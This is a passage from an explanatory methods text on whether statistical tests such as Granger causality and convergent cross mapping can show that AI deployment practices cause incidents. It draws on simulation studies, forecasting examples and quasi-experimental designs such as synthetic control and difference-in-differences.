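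The company should write down its reasons and forecasts before it knows the results. An explanation written after an incident may make a late reaction look planned, and a forecast revised afterwards would contain information that nobody had when they set S.

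## How often are the tests right when the answer is known?

Hidden drivers, changing products and companies that react to incidents can all mislead the two methods. Real data can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore write a computer model in which they decide whether X affects Y, generate data from it, and count how often each test gets the right answer. Sensitivity is the share of real effects that a test detects. Specificity is the share of cases without an effect in which it correctly reports none.

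### Two simulated viruses

Kramer and colleagues simulated influenza and RSV, another common winter virus, spreading through a population of 5 million. Catching one virus could change a person's chance of catching the other, both during the infection and for an average of 1, 4 or 13 weeks afterwards. They used six strengths of interaction, ranging from blocking the other virus completely to quadrupling the risk, and including no interaction. They generated 100 datasets for each of the 18 combinations of strength and duration.

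Every dataset contained ten years of weekly case counts. As in real surveillance, the counts left out most infections, including only 15% of influenza infections and 5% of RSV infections. Both viruses spread more easily in winter, so they had a shared driver. Kramer and colleagues gave the Granger tests and transfer entropy the exact weekly strength of this driver, which no analyst of real data would have.

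| Method | Average sensitivity | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Granger test | 80.6% | 31.0% |
| Transfer entropy | 92.1% | 33.3% |
| Convergent cross mapping | 72.1% | 33.1% |
| Generalised additive model | 85.2% | 72.5% |

At the 5% threshold, the Granger test, transfer entropy and CCM should each have given false positives in about 5% of the datasets with no interaction (a specificity of about 95%), but each gave them in about two-thirds. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 300 such datasets it would rarely change the rate by more than about 5 percentage points.

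A generalised additive model (GAM) is a regression that fits smooth curves instead of straight lines. The GAM fitted a yearly curve to each virus, then checked whether the two viruses departed from their curves together. Kramer and colleagues counted its answer as correct only if it also showed whether the viruses helped or hindered each other, which the three causal methods can't do. They don't know why the GAM did so well. But it measures correlation, which is the same in both directions, so with the coding agent it couldn't show whether missing approvals cause incidents or incidents change how many users require approval.

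The GAM consistently gave larger estimates for stronger interactions, but the estimates from the other three methods revealed little about strength. CCM's cross-map skill was often lower when the true interaction was stronger, so a company that ranked its deployment practices by cross-map skill might fix the wrong one first.

When Kramer and colleagues doubled the record to 20 years, most results hardly changed, perhaps because each winter looks much like the last. But one version of CCM, which compares the result with surrogates that keep the seasonal pattern, became almost incapable of recognising that there was no interaction. Removing random reporting errors tended to reduce missed interactions but increase false ones.

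They also tried real data from Hong Kong and Canada, where their earlier model of how the two viruses spread had found that each hinders the other. All the methods found an effect of influenza on RSV in Hong Kong, but CCM did not find one in Canada. The Granger test suggested a stronger effect in Canada than in Hong Kong, and transfer entropy suggested the reverse. The earlier model could be wrong, but the Granger test and transfer entropy can't both be right about where the effect is stronger.

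### What a positive result is worth

A sensitivity of 80.6% sounds respectable, but the value of a positive result also depends on how often the test gives one when there is no effect. Suppose a company suspects 100 links between its deployment practices and its incidents, and 20 of them are real. If a Granger test performed as it did on the viruses:

- real links with a positive result: 20 × 0.806 = about 16
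- absent links with a positive result: 80 × 0.69 = about 55
- share of positive results that are real: 16 ÷ (16 + 55) = about 23%

Before the test, each link had a 20% chance of being real. A positive Granger result raises that to only 23%. A positive result raises it to 21% for CCM, 26% for transfer entropy and 44% for the GAM. If the Granger test had the 95% specificity it should have had, with the same sensitivity, a positive result would raise the chance to 80%.

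A negative result from transfer entropy would lower the chance of a real interaction from 20% to about 6%, because that method rarely missed one. A negative Granger test would lower it only to 14%, and a negative CCM result only to 17%.

Positive results would still be unreliable if several tests agreed. If a Granger test and CCM made mistakes independently, a positive result from both would raise the chance that the link is causal to only 24%. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same shared driver can produce false positives in both, so the second positive result would usually add even less.

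Overall accuracy can hide all this. Five-sixths of the simulated datasets contained an interaction, so always answering "yes" would have been right 83% of the time, compared with about 72% for the Granger test.

### Where the tests do better

The results for ecology are much more encouraging. In *Inferring species interactions using Granger causality and convergent cross mapping*, Barraquand, Picoche and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods on several simulated communities. One was the pair of species that Sugihara and colleagues used to introduce CCM, in which chance plays no part. Another pair competed under random variation, and a third version added a temperature that affected both species equally. For each version they ran 500 simulations with the interactions and 500 without, usually for 300 time steps.

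The table shows how often each test reported an effect. They used a 10% threshold, so the "absent" columns should be close to 10%.

| Simulated system | Effect tested | Granger, effect present | Granger, effect absent | CCM, effect present | CCM, effect absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | Stronger | 100% | 11% | 100% | 17% |
| No randomness | Weaker | 51% | 11% | 57% | 27% |
| Random variation | Stronger | 100% | 8% | 100% | 12% |
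| Random variation | Weaker | 98% | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Random variation and shared temperature | Stronger | 98% | 35% | 100% | 39% |
| Random variation and shared temperature | Weaker | 39% | 36% | 100% | 42% |

The Granger test did about as well as CCM on the chaotic system where it was expected to fail. Barraquand and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results partly to an old way of choosing the number of lags, which had produced equations with more than ten. They used an information criterion instead, and needed only one or two lags to detect the effects in both directions in the well-known *Paramecium* and *Didinium* experiment.

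CCM also worked on data that violated its assumptions. It detected the links in many series simulated from a linear model with random shocks, which lacks the deterministic attractor that the theory assumes. CCM and Granger causality also usually agreed about individual simulations. Violating an assumption therefore doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, and Barraquand and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods by the purpose of the analysis instead of by how nonlinear the system seems.

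The shared temperature raised false positives to between three and four times the intended rate for most of the tests. The Granger test was positive for the weaker effect almost as often when the effect was absent as when it was present, so a positive result would raise a 20% chance that the effect was real to only 21%. Without the shared temperature, a positive result for the stronger effect would raise the same 20% chance to 75%.

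Including temperature in the Granger equation didn't help, because the equation estimated temperature's effect poorly. The temperature was seasonal and correlated from one step to the next, and the species responded to it nonlinearly. When Barraquand and colleagues replaced it with a temperature that varied without any pattern, the estimates improved.

They also tried ignoring small effects by counting a link only if the logarithm of the ratio of error variances exceeded 0.04. False positives from the Granger test fell back to about 10%, but the test then found the weaker effect in only 14% of the simulations that contained it. Such a cutoff can't remove a large false link. In the earlier example where model releases drive both X and Y, the log ratio would be ln(2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.29, even though X has no effect on Y.

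Kramer and colleagues suggest another reason why the methods work better on predators and prey than on viruses. A predator reduces the number of prey directly, whereas one virus changes an individual's chance of catching another, which changes how many people become infected, some of whom appear in the data. AI incidents in a news database look more like the virus case. A missing approval lets a mistake through, the mistake sometimes does damage, and a few of the users harmed talk to a journalist. A company's own logs would shorten that chain considerably.

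### Breaking a test that works

A test can perform well in one setting and badly in another that looks almost the same. Cobey and Baskerville found two settings of their two-strain model in which CCM worked well under the rule that the best lag must point to the past. The settings differed only in how easily one strain spread, with a transmission rate of either 0.30 or 0.32. They then let the rate drift steadily from one value to the other over 100 years of monthly data:

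| Transmission rate | Real effects missed, out of 100 runs | False effects reported, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.32 | 12 | 1 |
| Drifting from 0.30 to 0.32 | 29 | 44 |

CCM worked when the rate was fixed at either end of its range, but not when the rate drifted between them. A positive result would be strong evidence of causation with either fixed rate, but with the drifting rate it would raise a 20% chance of causation to only about 29%. The rate drifted by only 7% over a century, and an analyst looking at the case counts might never notice the change.

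Their other experiment started the simulated epidemics far from their usual pattern, as with a newly arrived disease. Once the epidemics had settled, CCM found the real effect in all 100 runs. In the first 100 years, it found the effect in only 19 runs and reported an effect in the wrong direction in 21. Most AI products are more like the newly arrived disease.

Cobey and Baskerville also checked results for which they didn't know the answer. They analysed childhood infections in New York, then ran the same analysis on records from Chicago for the same period. The biology should be similar in both cities, but none of the links found in New York appeared in Chicago. When they rebuilt the attractors by a different method, only one of the eight links from the two cities reappeared in the same city. They concluded that the results were untrustworthy. Two companies with similar coding agents could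 make the same comparison before acting on either company's result.

Noise also causes failures, and its source matters. Process noise is random events that change the system itself, such as a faulty update that makes users more cautious for weeks. Measurement noise affects only the record, as when a journalist misses an incident. Yuan and Shou simulated two species, where the first affects the second but not the reverse. They tested many combinations of the two kinds of noise, with 1,000 runs for each. Hidden cycles, such as changes in light, also affected one or both species.

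The Granger test needed some process noise to work, and often needed more of it as measurement noise grew. CCM did very well without noise when each species had its own hidden cycle. When only the first species had one, CCM did poorly with or without noise, probably because the species synchronised without noise and were no longer deterministic with it. Neither method reliably detected the true effect at the highest level of either kind of noise.

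Yuan and Shou know of no method that reliably separates process noise from measurement noise without knowing the form of the underlying equations. This is a problem for analysts of AI incidents because measurement noise can produce a false effect as well as hide a real one. Suppose users switch approval back on when they experience more harm, and the incident database captures only a random fraction of that harm. Their settings then contain information about the true level of harm that is missing from the database. As a result, past settings improve forecasts of recorded incidents, and a Granger test indicates that settings drive incidents, even if the only effect runs from harm to settings.

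### Would AI incident data be easier or harder?

The virus figures shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because a method's specificity can depend heavily on how much data the analyst has. In the example where releases drive both series, a Granger test with two lags would report a false effect in about 60% of 26-week records and in nearly all 104-week records, so its specificity would fall from about 40% to almost zero as the company collected more data.

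The epidemic data probably made the task unusually hard. Both viruses peaked every winter, so they rose and fell together, and ten years of data contained only ten epidemics. AI use has weekly and holiday patterns, but few kinds of AI incident should have such a dominant yearly cycle. Kramer and colleagues expect that the methods might do better on infections with less regular outbreaks.

In other respects the simulated epidemics were far easier than AI incident data:

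- They provided 520 weeks of data, compared with 104 for the invented company.
- If a fifth of the population caught influenza in a year, the record would contain 150,000 cases. The invented company records about 1,300 incidents a year, and the news-based driverless-car series has 75 in more than ten years.
- Standard checks classed all but 2 of the 1,800 datasets as stationary, and the researchers removed those two. Both of the company's series would fail the definition.
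- The share of infections recorded stayed the same apart from random error, whereas publicity can change the share of AI incidents recorded.
- The only outside driver was the season, and the researchers knew its exact strength.

Having few incidents should mainly reduce sensitivity. Weak data make both real and false links harder to detect, so the proportion of false positives might even be lower than for the viruses. Drift, unknown drivers and changes in recording tend to raise it. These studies can't establish whether specificity for AI incidents would be 20% or 80%, and a company that assumed the textbook 95% would have no evidence for it.

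The GAM's relative success is the result least likely to carry over to AI data. The GAM worked by removing a pattern that was the same every year, and model releases and price cuts don't arrive on the same date each year. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how strong the seasonal driver was.

### A simulation for AI incidents

Researchers could measure the tests' error rates on AI data directly by simulating a company like the one in the running example. Each simulated user would have a level of experience, a type of job and an approval setting, which determine the chance of an incident in a session. A second part of the model would determine which incidents someone notices, when they report them and whether a database accepts them. The analyst would see only weekly totals.

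*Composable Causality* (2026) offers a possible starting point. It tests eight causal discovery algorithms on simulated series with known links, including versions with trends, seasons, drift and missing values. In one version, whether a value is missing depends on the missing value itself, much as minor AI incidents are less likely to reach a database than serious ones. The AI simulation would need some further features:

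| Feature | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Effect of running without approval on the risk per session | Halves it, none, raises it by half, triples it |
| Recorded incidents | One every seven weeks, 25 a week, 2,500 a week |
| Length of record | 26, 104 or 520 weeks |
| Hidden driver | None, releases that bring harder jobs, releases that also make the agent safer |
| Share of incidents recorded | Constant, or doubling after media coverage |
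| Company's response | None, more approval after bad weeks, more approval before risky launches |
| Changes of default | One, or six on unrelated dates |

One incident every seven weeks roughly matches the driverless-car series. The settings make 1,296 combinations, of which 324 have no true effect. With 1,000 datasets for each combination, researchers could estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. They should report every combination separately, because an average would depend on how many easy cases they chose to include.

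Researchers could also rerun the simulation over the same 104 weeks, with the same users and releases, holding X at 30% and then at 50%. The difference in incidents would be the true effect of the practice, which is what the company cares about. They could then check whether a test that detects an effect also gets its direction and approximate size right.

To keep the comparison fair, one team should generate the data and another should analyse them without knowing the answers. The second team should fix its lags, embedding dimensions and significance thresholds in advance. It should also run simple regressions, because one beat all three causal methods on the viruses.

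A useful target would be a test whose positive result raises the probability of a real effect from 20% to 80%. Positive results would have to be 16 times as common when the effect is real as when it is absent, for example with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If a method reached this target only when there was no hidden driver, the company would have to rule one out before relying on a positive result.

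Passing such a trial would be weaker evidence than failing it, because the simulation contains only the complications its designers thought of. The company could partly address this by using its real incident series as a base, which would preserve the real trends, gaps and reporting delays. It would pair the series with artificial versions of X that can't have affected it, then count how often the test reports an effect. To measure sensitivity, it would add invented incidents that follow the artificial X by a chosen number of weeks. But an artificial X wouldn't respond to real model releases, so the company would have to build in any shared driver itself.

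## What are the tests still good for in monitoring?

A forecast can be useful even if nobody knows what causes what. In the earlier example where model releases drive both series, the share of sessions without human approval (X) has no effect on the incident rate (Y) but still improves forecasts of it. When X rises, the company could tell customers to back up their files.

Investigators can also use the tests to choose which logs to read. Suppose X forecasts deleted files but not leaked passwords. Investigators could read the logs of 100 recent deletions and judge whether a person asked to approve each command would have noticed the mistake. Those logs would be better evidence of cause than the two series.

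How accurate a warning needs to be depends on what the company does about it. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* reports that predictions of hospital trends in New York from virus levels in sewage had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 81% when the threshold for a change was 10%. If warnings about the coding agent were equally accurate, and 10 of the 104 weeks preceded a real rise in incidents, the company would get about 6 correct warnings and 18 false ones. That would be acceptable if someone spent an afternoon reading logs after each warning, but not if the company switched the agent off each time.

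### Two attempts to forecast hospital admissions

People infected with the coronavirus shed it into sewage, and some of them later go to hospital. Infections drive both virus levels in wastewater and hospital admissions, but wastewater data can still be useful if they improve forecasts of admissions.

*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used wastewater samples from 36 treatment plants in Virginia to forecast COVID-19 admissions between October 2021 and December 2023. The study repeated Granger tests over windows of about 10 to 16 weeks. During surges, wastewater mostly appeared to lead admissions by one or two weeks, but at other times the link could weaken or reverse.

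They also made forecasts four weeks ahead, each with a range that should contain the true number of admissions 95% of the time. During surges, the range contained the true number in 65.9% of cases when the model included wastewater data, compared with 43.1% when it used only past admissions. Wastewater data still helped, though less, when they simulated a reporting delay of one or two weeks.

Wastewater data may not explain all of the improvement, because the two models also had different structures. When Adiga and colleagues added wastewater data to the type of model that had used only past admissions, the figure for surges was 43.7%, almost no better than without it. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, since each window left only 8 to 14 points to estimate five coefficients per equation.

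In Germany, virus levels in wastewater led COVID-19 hospital admissions but didn't improve the best forecasts. In *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025) found that virus levels correlated most strongly with admissions eight days later, with a correlation of 0.86. They also forecast admissions seven days ahead in 68 test periods. Their best model used only past admissions and had an average error of 4.76%. Adding wastewater data raised the error to 5.42%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

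Past admissions probably already contained most of the information that wastewater data could add to the forecast. Each admissions figure was also a seven-day average, so six of the seven days behind the next day's figure had already happened, which made the series easy to forecast from its own past values.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a predictor appears useful. Adding wastewater data to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, reduced its error from 8.54% to 6.62%. An analyst who tried only that model might have reported that wastewater data helped, although the best model without it had a lower error than either version.

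A measure of AI use could therefore lead incidents by a week and correlate strongly with them, yet add nothing to a good forecast based on past incidents. It is more likely to help if incident reports arrive late. A random forest that used only wastewater data had an error of 6.66%, so wastewater data could have been used in place of missing admissions data.

### Checking a forecast on later data

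*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) offers a good template. The researchers forecast COVID-19 cases in 306 American hospital regions, 7 to 21 days ahead, with and without each of five indicators, including a survey about illness in the community and Google searches for loss of smell or taste. Both versions used past cases in the same way, so only the indicator differed. For every forecast date, the researchers re-estimated both versions using the previous 21 days of data and, except for the Google searches, used only figures available at the time.

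This precaution matters because organisations often revise early figures. Using the final figures made the forecasts look up to 10% more accurate than they would have been in practice. It also hid a difference between two indicators built from insurance claims, one of which needed much larger revisions.

McDonald and colleagues also replaced each indicator with random noise drawn from its own history, and the noise gave essentially no improvement. The real indicators gave modest improvements, mainly when cases were flat or falling. Only the Google searches helped on average when cases were rising, which is when an early warning is most needed.

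The coding-agent company could estimate two equations on weeks 1 to 52, one with X and one without, and use both to forecast week 53. It would then add week 53 to the data, forecast week 54, and continue to week 104. Suppose the average squared error over these 52 weeks is 1.30 without X and 1.17 with it, a reduction of 10%. With 5 million sessions a week and a true rate of about 5 incidents per million, even someone who knew the true risk exactly would have an average squared error of 1. At most 0.30 of the error could be removed, and adding X removed 0.13.

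To check whether luck could explain the improvement, the analyst calculates the difference between the two squared errors for each week. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 and don't depend on one another, the standard error of their average is

0.9 ÷ √52 = about 0.125

The improvement is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. If it stayed the same size, the company would need more than three years of forecasts to be reasonably sure it was real.

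X is also a poor early warning because it changed mainly in week 60. A better measure would change often and before harm occurs. A count of near misses might do this, and the company could, for example, count destructive commands that a safeguard blocked. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

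### When a good warning stops working

Google Flu Trends estimated current influenza levels from web searches, and had large errors in the 2012/13 season. People may search for influenza more because of news coverage or a change to the search engine, even if illness hasn't increased. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected the estimates using the previous three weeks of both Google's figures and official influenza rates. This reduced the error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012/13. AI usage data would probably also work better alongside recent incident data than in place of it.

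A warning can also stop working because people act on it. Suppose blocked commands double, and the company correctly forecasts 8 incidents per million sessions next week instead of the usual 4. It then requires approval for risky commands, and the rate stays at 4. The company has prevented the rise, but the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. If the company re-estimates its equation on many such weeks, blocked commands will seem to predict incidents less well, and the company may miss the next rise.

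Responding to a warning can also make a false one look correct. If investigators normally find 40% of incidents but find 60% when they search harder after a warning, the recorded rate rises by half even if the actual rate stays the same.

The company should therefore record each warning and what people did in response in its decision log. It should also check a random sample of sessions every week, with the same effort whether or not there has been a warning. That would keep the incident series comparable over time, though it wouldn't show how many incidents would have occurred if nobody had acted.

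### A testing procedure

A company that wants to test whether a practice leads incidents can avoid many common errors by working in this order:

1. Write down the hypothesis, the lags and the significance threshold before looking at the incidents. For CCM, also fix the embedding dimension and the library lengths. The lags should come from knowledge of how the harm arises. Bruns and Stern, in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, found that with limited data, information criteria tend to choose too many lags, which tends to produce false positives. If the existing data suggested the hypothesis, test it on new data.
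2. Date each incident by when it happened, and leave out recent weeks for which reports are still arriving. To check an early warning, use only what the company knew when it would have made each forecast.
3. In a Granger test, model the number of incidents with sessions as the exposure, and allow for more variation than a Poisson model does.
4. Include known drivers, such as model releases, price changes and media coverage, and use a negative control to look for unknown ones.
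5. Test both directions. If past incidents also help forecast the practice, users or the company may be reacting to incidents.
6. Compare the result with surrogates that keep the series' dependence on its past, unlike the shuffled wastewater values that Adiga and colleagues used. Yuan and Shou list alternatives, including shifting a whole series in time and the block bootstrap, which builds a new series from randomly chosen stretches of the original.
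7. Simulate the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Add an effect large enough to matter to artificial data with the same number of weeks and incidents, then count how often the test detects it. If it rarely does, collect more data before running the real test.
8. Repeat the test in other periods and, if possible, on other products. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined possible predictors of inflation and economic growth in seven countries from 1959 to 1999. How well a predictor had worked in the past was largely unrelated to how well it worked later.
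9. Report every test, including those that used other lags, dates or definitions of an incident.

### The cost of searching

Suppose the company tests ten deployment practices against eight kinds of harm. That makes 80 tests. If no practice affects any harm and every assumption of the tests holds, it should still expect 80 × 0.05 = 4 false positives at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

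1 − 0.95⁸⁰ = about 98%

Trying four choices of lag in both directions would increase the number of tests from 80 to 640 and the expected number of false positives from 4 to 32. If a report mentioned only the most impressive result, readers could not tell how many tests had been run.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 80 = 0.000625, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. But a test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the original threshold would now have only about a 27% chance.

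The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results, which is often more useful when choosing what to investigate. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k ÷ 80. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.0011 and 0.0018, and the rest all exceed 0.05:

| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
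|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.000625 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.001875 | 0.000625 |

All three results pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but only the smallest p-value passes the Bonferroni correction.

The company could also search one year's data and retest the positive results on the next year's. If 4 false positives arose purely by chance, only about 0.2 of them should pass again on average.

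None of these methods can fix a test that gives far more false positives than it should, as the Granger test did on Kramer and colleagues' simulated viruses. A hidden driver can produce very small p-values, and if it persists, it will produce the same false link the next year.

### Null results when incidents are few

A test may give a null result because it had little chance of detecting an effect. Suppose a smaller company has 100,000 sessions a week and 4 incidents per million sessions, or about 10 expected incidents in 26 weeks. It then makes running without approval the default, which raises the true rate by half, to about 16 expected incidents in the next 26 weeks. A simple comparison of the two periods would detect the increase only about 17% of the time, and a Granger test is unlikely to do better.

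If the company happened to record 10 incidents before the change and 15 after it, the 95% confidence interval would range from a drop of about a third to more than a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true increase, the company would need to record about 80 incidents before the change and 120 after it, which would take nearly four years on each side. A company with 5 million sessions a week would almost never miss such an increase in the original 52 weeks.

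Seeing no incidents can also be weak evidence of safety. Even if the true rate were 6 per million sessions, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 500,000.

Mengesha and colleagues write that one of the main problems with raw incident counts is treating sparse data as an absence of harm. When the evidence can't support even a rough estimate, they consider declining to give one a valid finding.

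A null result is more informative if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. If the larger company's interval for the new default's effect on later incidents ran from −10% to +12%, the company could rule out a 50% increase at the lags it tested, provided the model's assumptions held. The default could still cause harm within the same week, or extra precautions could be hiding its effect.

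### Wording the findings

Instead of reporting only that X Granger-causes Y, the company should describe the forecast, what the analyst compared it with, and the period. For a positive result, the company could write:

We forecast incidents for weeks 53 to 104 using past incidents, sessions and model releases. Adding the share of sessions without approval in the previous two weeks reduced the average squared error by 15%. This was one of three planned tests, and the result remains significant after correcting for all three. We don't know whether restoring approval would reduce incidents, because harder jobs could explain changes in both the share and the number of incidents. We will use the share to decide when to inspect logs.

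A null result from the smaller company needs the number of incidents and the power:

> We did not detect a link between running without approval and later incidents. We recorded only 25 incidents in 52 weeks, and our test had about a 17% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The data are consistent with anything from a one-third fall in incidents to a tripling, so they are not evidence that running without approval is safe.

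If the result changes between periods, the company should report each period instead of only the average:

> Including the share of sessions without approval improved our incident forecasts by 12% in the first half-year, but made them 3% and 5% worse in the next two half-years. The relationship may have changed, or the first result may have been chance. We will not use this measure as a warning unless it improves forecasts in new data.

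## Which designs show more than temporal precedence can?

To learn whether restoring human approval would reduce incidents, the company has to estimate what the incident rate would have been without the new default. *Best practices for moving from correlation to causation in ecological research*, by Correia, Dee and colleagues, points out that neither a close fit nor accurate forecasts can confirm such an estimate. George Sugihara, who helped develop CCM, is a coauthor.

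Every causal claim relies on some assumption that data can't verify, but an analyst can often replace an implausible assumption with a more plausible one by changing the comparison. Interrupted time series, synthetic control, difference-in-differences and randomised trials all do this. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a careful study with a weaker design can be more convincing than a careless trial.

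### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares the incident rate after a change with a continuation of its earlier level and trend. For the coding agent, the equation could be

Y(t) = c + bt + d × After(t) + f × (weeks since the change) + error

After(t) is 0 before the new default and 1 from then on, and the number of weeks since the change stays at 0 until the change happens. The coefficient d is the sudden jump in incidents per million sessions, and f is the change in slope.

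Allowing for the trend can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the incident rate was already climbing by 0.02 a week before week 60. The midpoint of weeks 66 to 104 is 55 weeks after the midpoint of weeks 1 to 59, so the trend alone would raise the average by 55 × 0.02 = 1.1. If the average rose by 2, the trend would account for more than half of the rise.

The key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued if the default had not changed. This fails if something else affects incidents at about the same time. Because the default changed only once, the analyst can't separate its effect from that of the stronger model released in week 58. The assumption also fails if the company changed the default in response to an unusually good or bad few weeks. As with the lags in a Granger test, the analyst should decide in advance how soon the effect should appear.

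### Before and after deepfake policies

Abraham and colleagues used a simpler before-and-after comparison to study 22 events that might have affected deepfake incidents. They adjusted the number of incidents for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, then compared the average for the three months before each event with the average for the three months after. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, with p-values corrected for the number of tests.

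| Event | Month | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California law on deepfakes | January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
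| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that TikTok's policy worked because a platform controls what its users can post, while laws and declarations failed because they can't reach anonymous users. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The database averaged 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month over the following 15 months. At those rates, the six months around TikTok's change would contain only one or two incidents, so one or two news stories could account for much of the fall.

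Another reason for doubt is that adjusted risk rose by 1.77 after Facebook's contest to build deepfake detectors, almost exactly as much as it fell after TikTok's update in August 2020. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have helped people discover how to evade detection. But if the series can change that much for unrelated reasons, the fall after TikTok's update could also have been unrelated. The incidents also come from every platform, not just TikTok.

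They also grouped the policies into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. Adjusted risk rose by 1.00 after the early laws and platform bans of January 2020, and by 1.12 after a wave of standards in January 2022. They say both rises are consistent with an existing upward trend. If a series climbs by 0.1 a month, its average will rise by 0.6 from one six-month period to the next even if the policies have no effect, so an interrupted time series includes the trend.

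The null results aren't decisive either. The EU AI Act's first obligations didn't apply until February 2025, so its entry into force was unlikely to reduce deepfakes within three months. Abraham and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive because nobody assigned the policies at random and other events may have happened in the same months. As with their 17 driverless-car events, the data are too sparse to show much about any one policy.

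### Synthetic control

If some places don't get the change, the analyst can use them to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose the company introduces its new default only in Canada. A synthetic control is a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen so that its incident rate closely follows Canada's before the change:

| Incidents per million sessions | Before | After |
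|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Australia | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Synthetic control (60% Britain, 40% Australia) | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Canada | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The estimated effect is 6.0 − 4.7 = 1.3 incidents per million sessions. Comparing Canada before and after would give 2.0, which includes a rise of 0.7 that the default probably didn't cause. A real analysis would match the two series week by week, not just on average.

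The key assumption is that the weighted average would have kept following Canada if the default hadn't changed. A model released worldwide in week 58 is no longer a problem if it affects the other countries in the same way. But something that happens only in Canada, such as a large bank signing up, can still look like an effect of the default. With many countries and only a few weeks of data, the analyst may also find weights that match Canada's random ups and downs before the default changes but not after.

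The analyst can check the result by repeating the analysis for every other country, as if that country had received the new default. If Canada shows the largest gap out of 20 countries, the p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. With fewer countries, even the largest gap would have a p-value above the usual 5% threshold.

### Staggered rollouts

In a staggered rollout, different groups receive a change on different dates. Difference-in-differences compares the change in incidents among groups that have the new default with the change among groups that don't have it yet. Suppose the rate rises from 4.0 to 6.0 for customers who have just received it, and from 4.2 to 4.9 for those still waiting:

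(6.0 − 4.0) − (4.9 − 4.2) = 1.3

The two groups can start at different levels, but the analyst must make the parallel trends assumption, which is that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the new default. This assumption fails if the company first gives the new default to customers whose work is becoming safer, or if customers choose to switch when they start a risky project. Similar trends before the rollout make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

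Using customers who already have the default as the comparison group can also hide an effect. Suppose the default adds 0.05 incidents per million for every week a customer has had it, because users gradually become less careful. Group A gets it in week 20 and group B in week 40. Between weeks 40 and 60, the rate rises by 1.0 in both groups, so comparing B with A gives an estimated effect of zero. Newer methods avoid this by using only groups that don't have the default yet as the comparison.

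He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used such a method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and treated the date of the first such file as the adoption date. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that hadn't adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months.

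They first fitted a model to the projects without Cursor and to the adopters' months before adoption. It allowed for differences between projects, for changes that affected all projects in a given month, and for features such as a project's size and number of contributors. They then predicted what each adopter would have done without Cursor and subtracted the prediction from what happened:

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Significant at 5%? |
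|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% | No |
| Lines of code added | +29% | Yes |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30% | Yes |
| Duplicated code | +7% | No |
| Code complexity | +42% | Yes |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise, but the gain disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted.

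He and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier trends between adopters and the comparison group. They left the month just before adoption out of this check because developers might have tried Cursor before adding the configuration file. But earlier trends wouldn't reveal whether a team adopted Cursor because it was about to build a large new feature, which would also produce a burst of new code. The file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and projects in either group may have used other AI tools. The study therefore estimates the effect of visibly adopting Cursor on top of whatever tools people already used.

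Without a comparison group, the effect of adopting an agent can look very large. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined 11 projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands. The median rise in activity was 223% in projects with a substantial history. It was 5,483% in projects with six or fewer earlier commits, but new projects that survive nearly always become more active. The study does not treat either figure as an effect of the agent.

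He et al. measured warnings rather than harm, and some warnings are false alarms. A project's public history rarely shows whether an agent deleted somebody's files, so a similar study of incidents would need incident records from each customer, which in practice means the developer's logs.

### Randomly withholding a change

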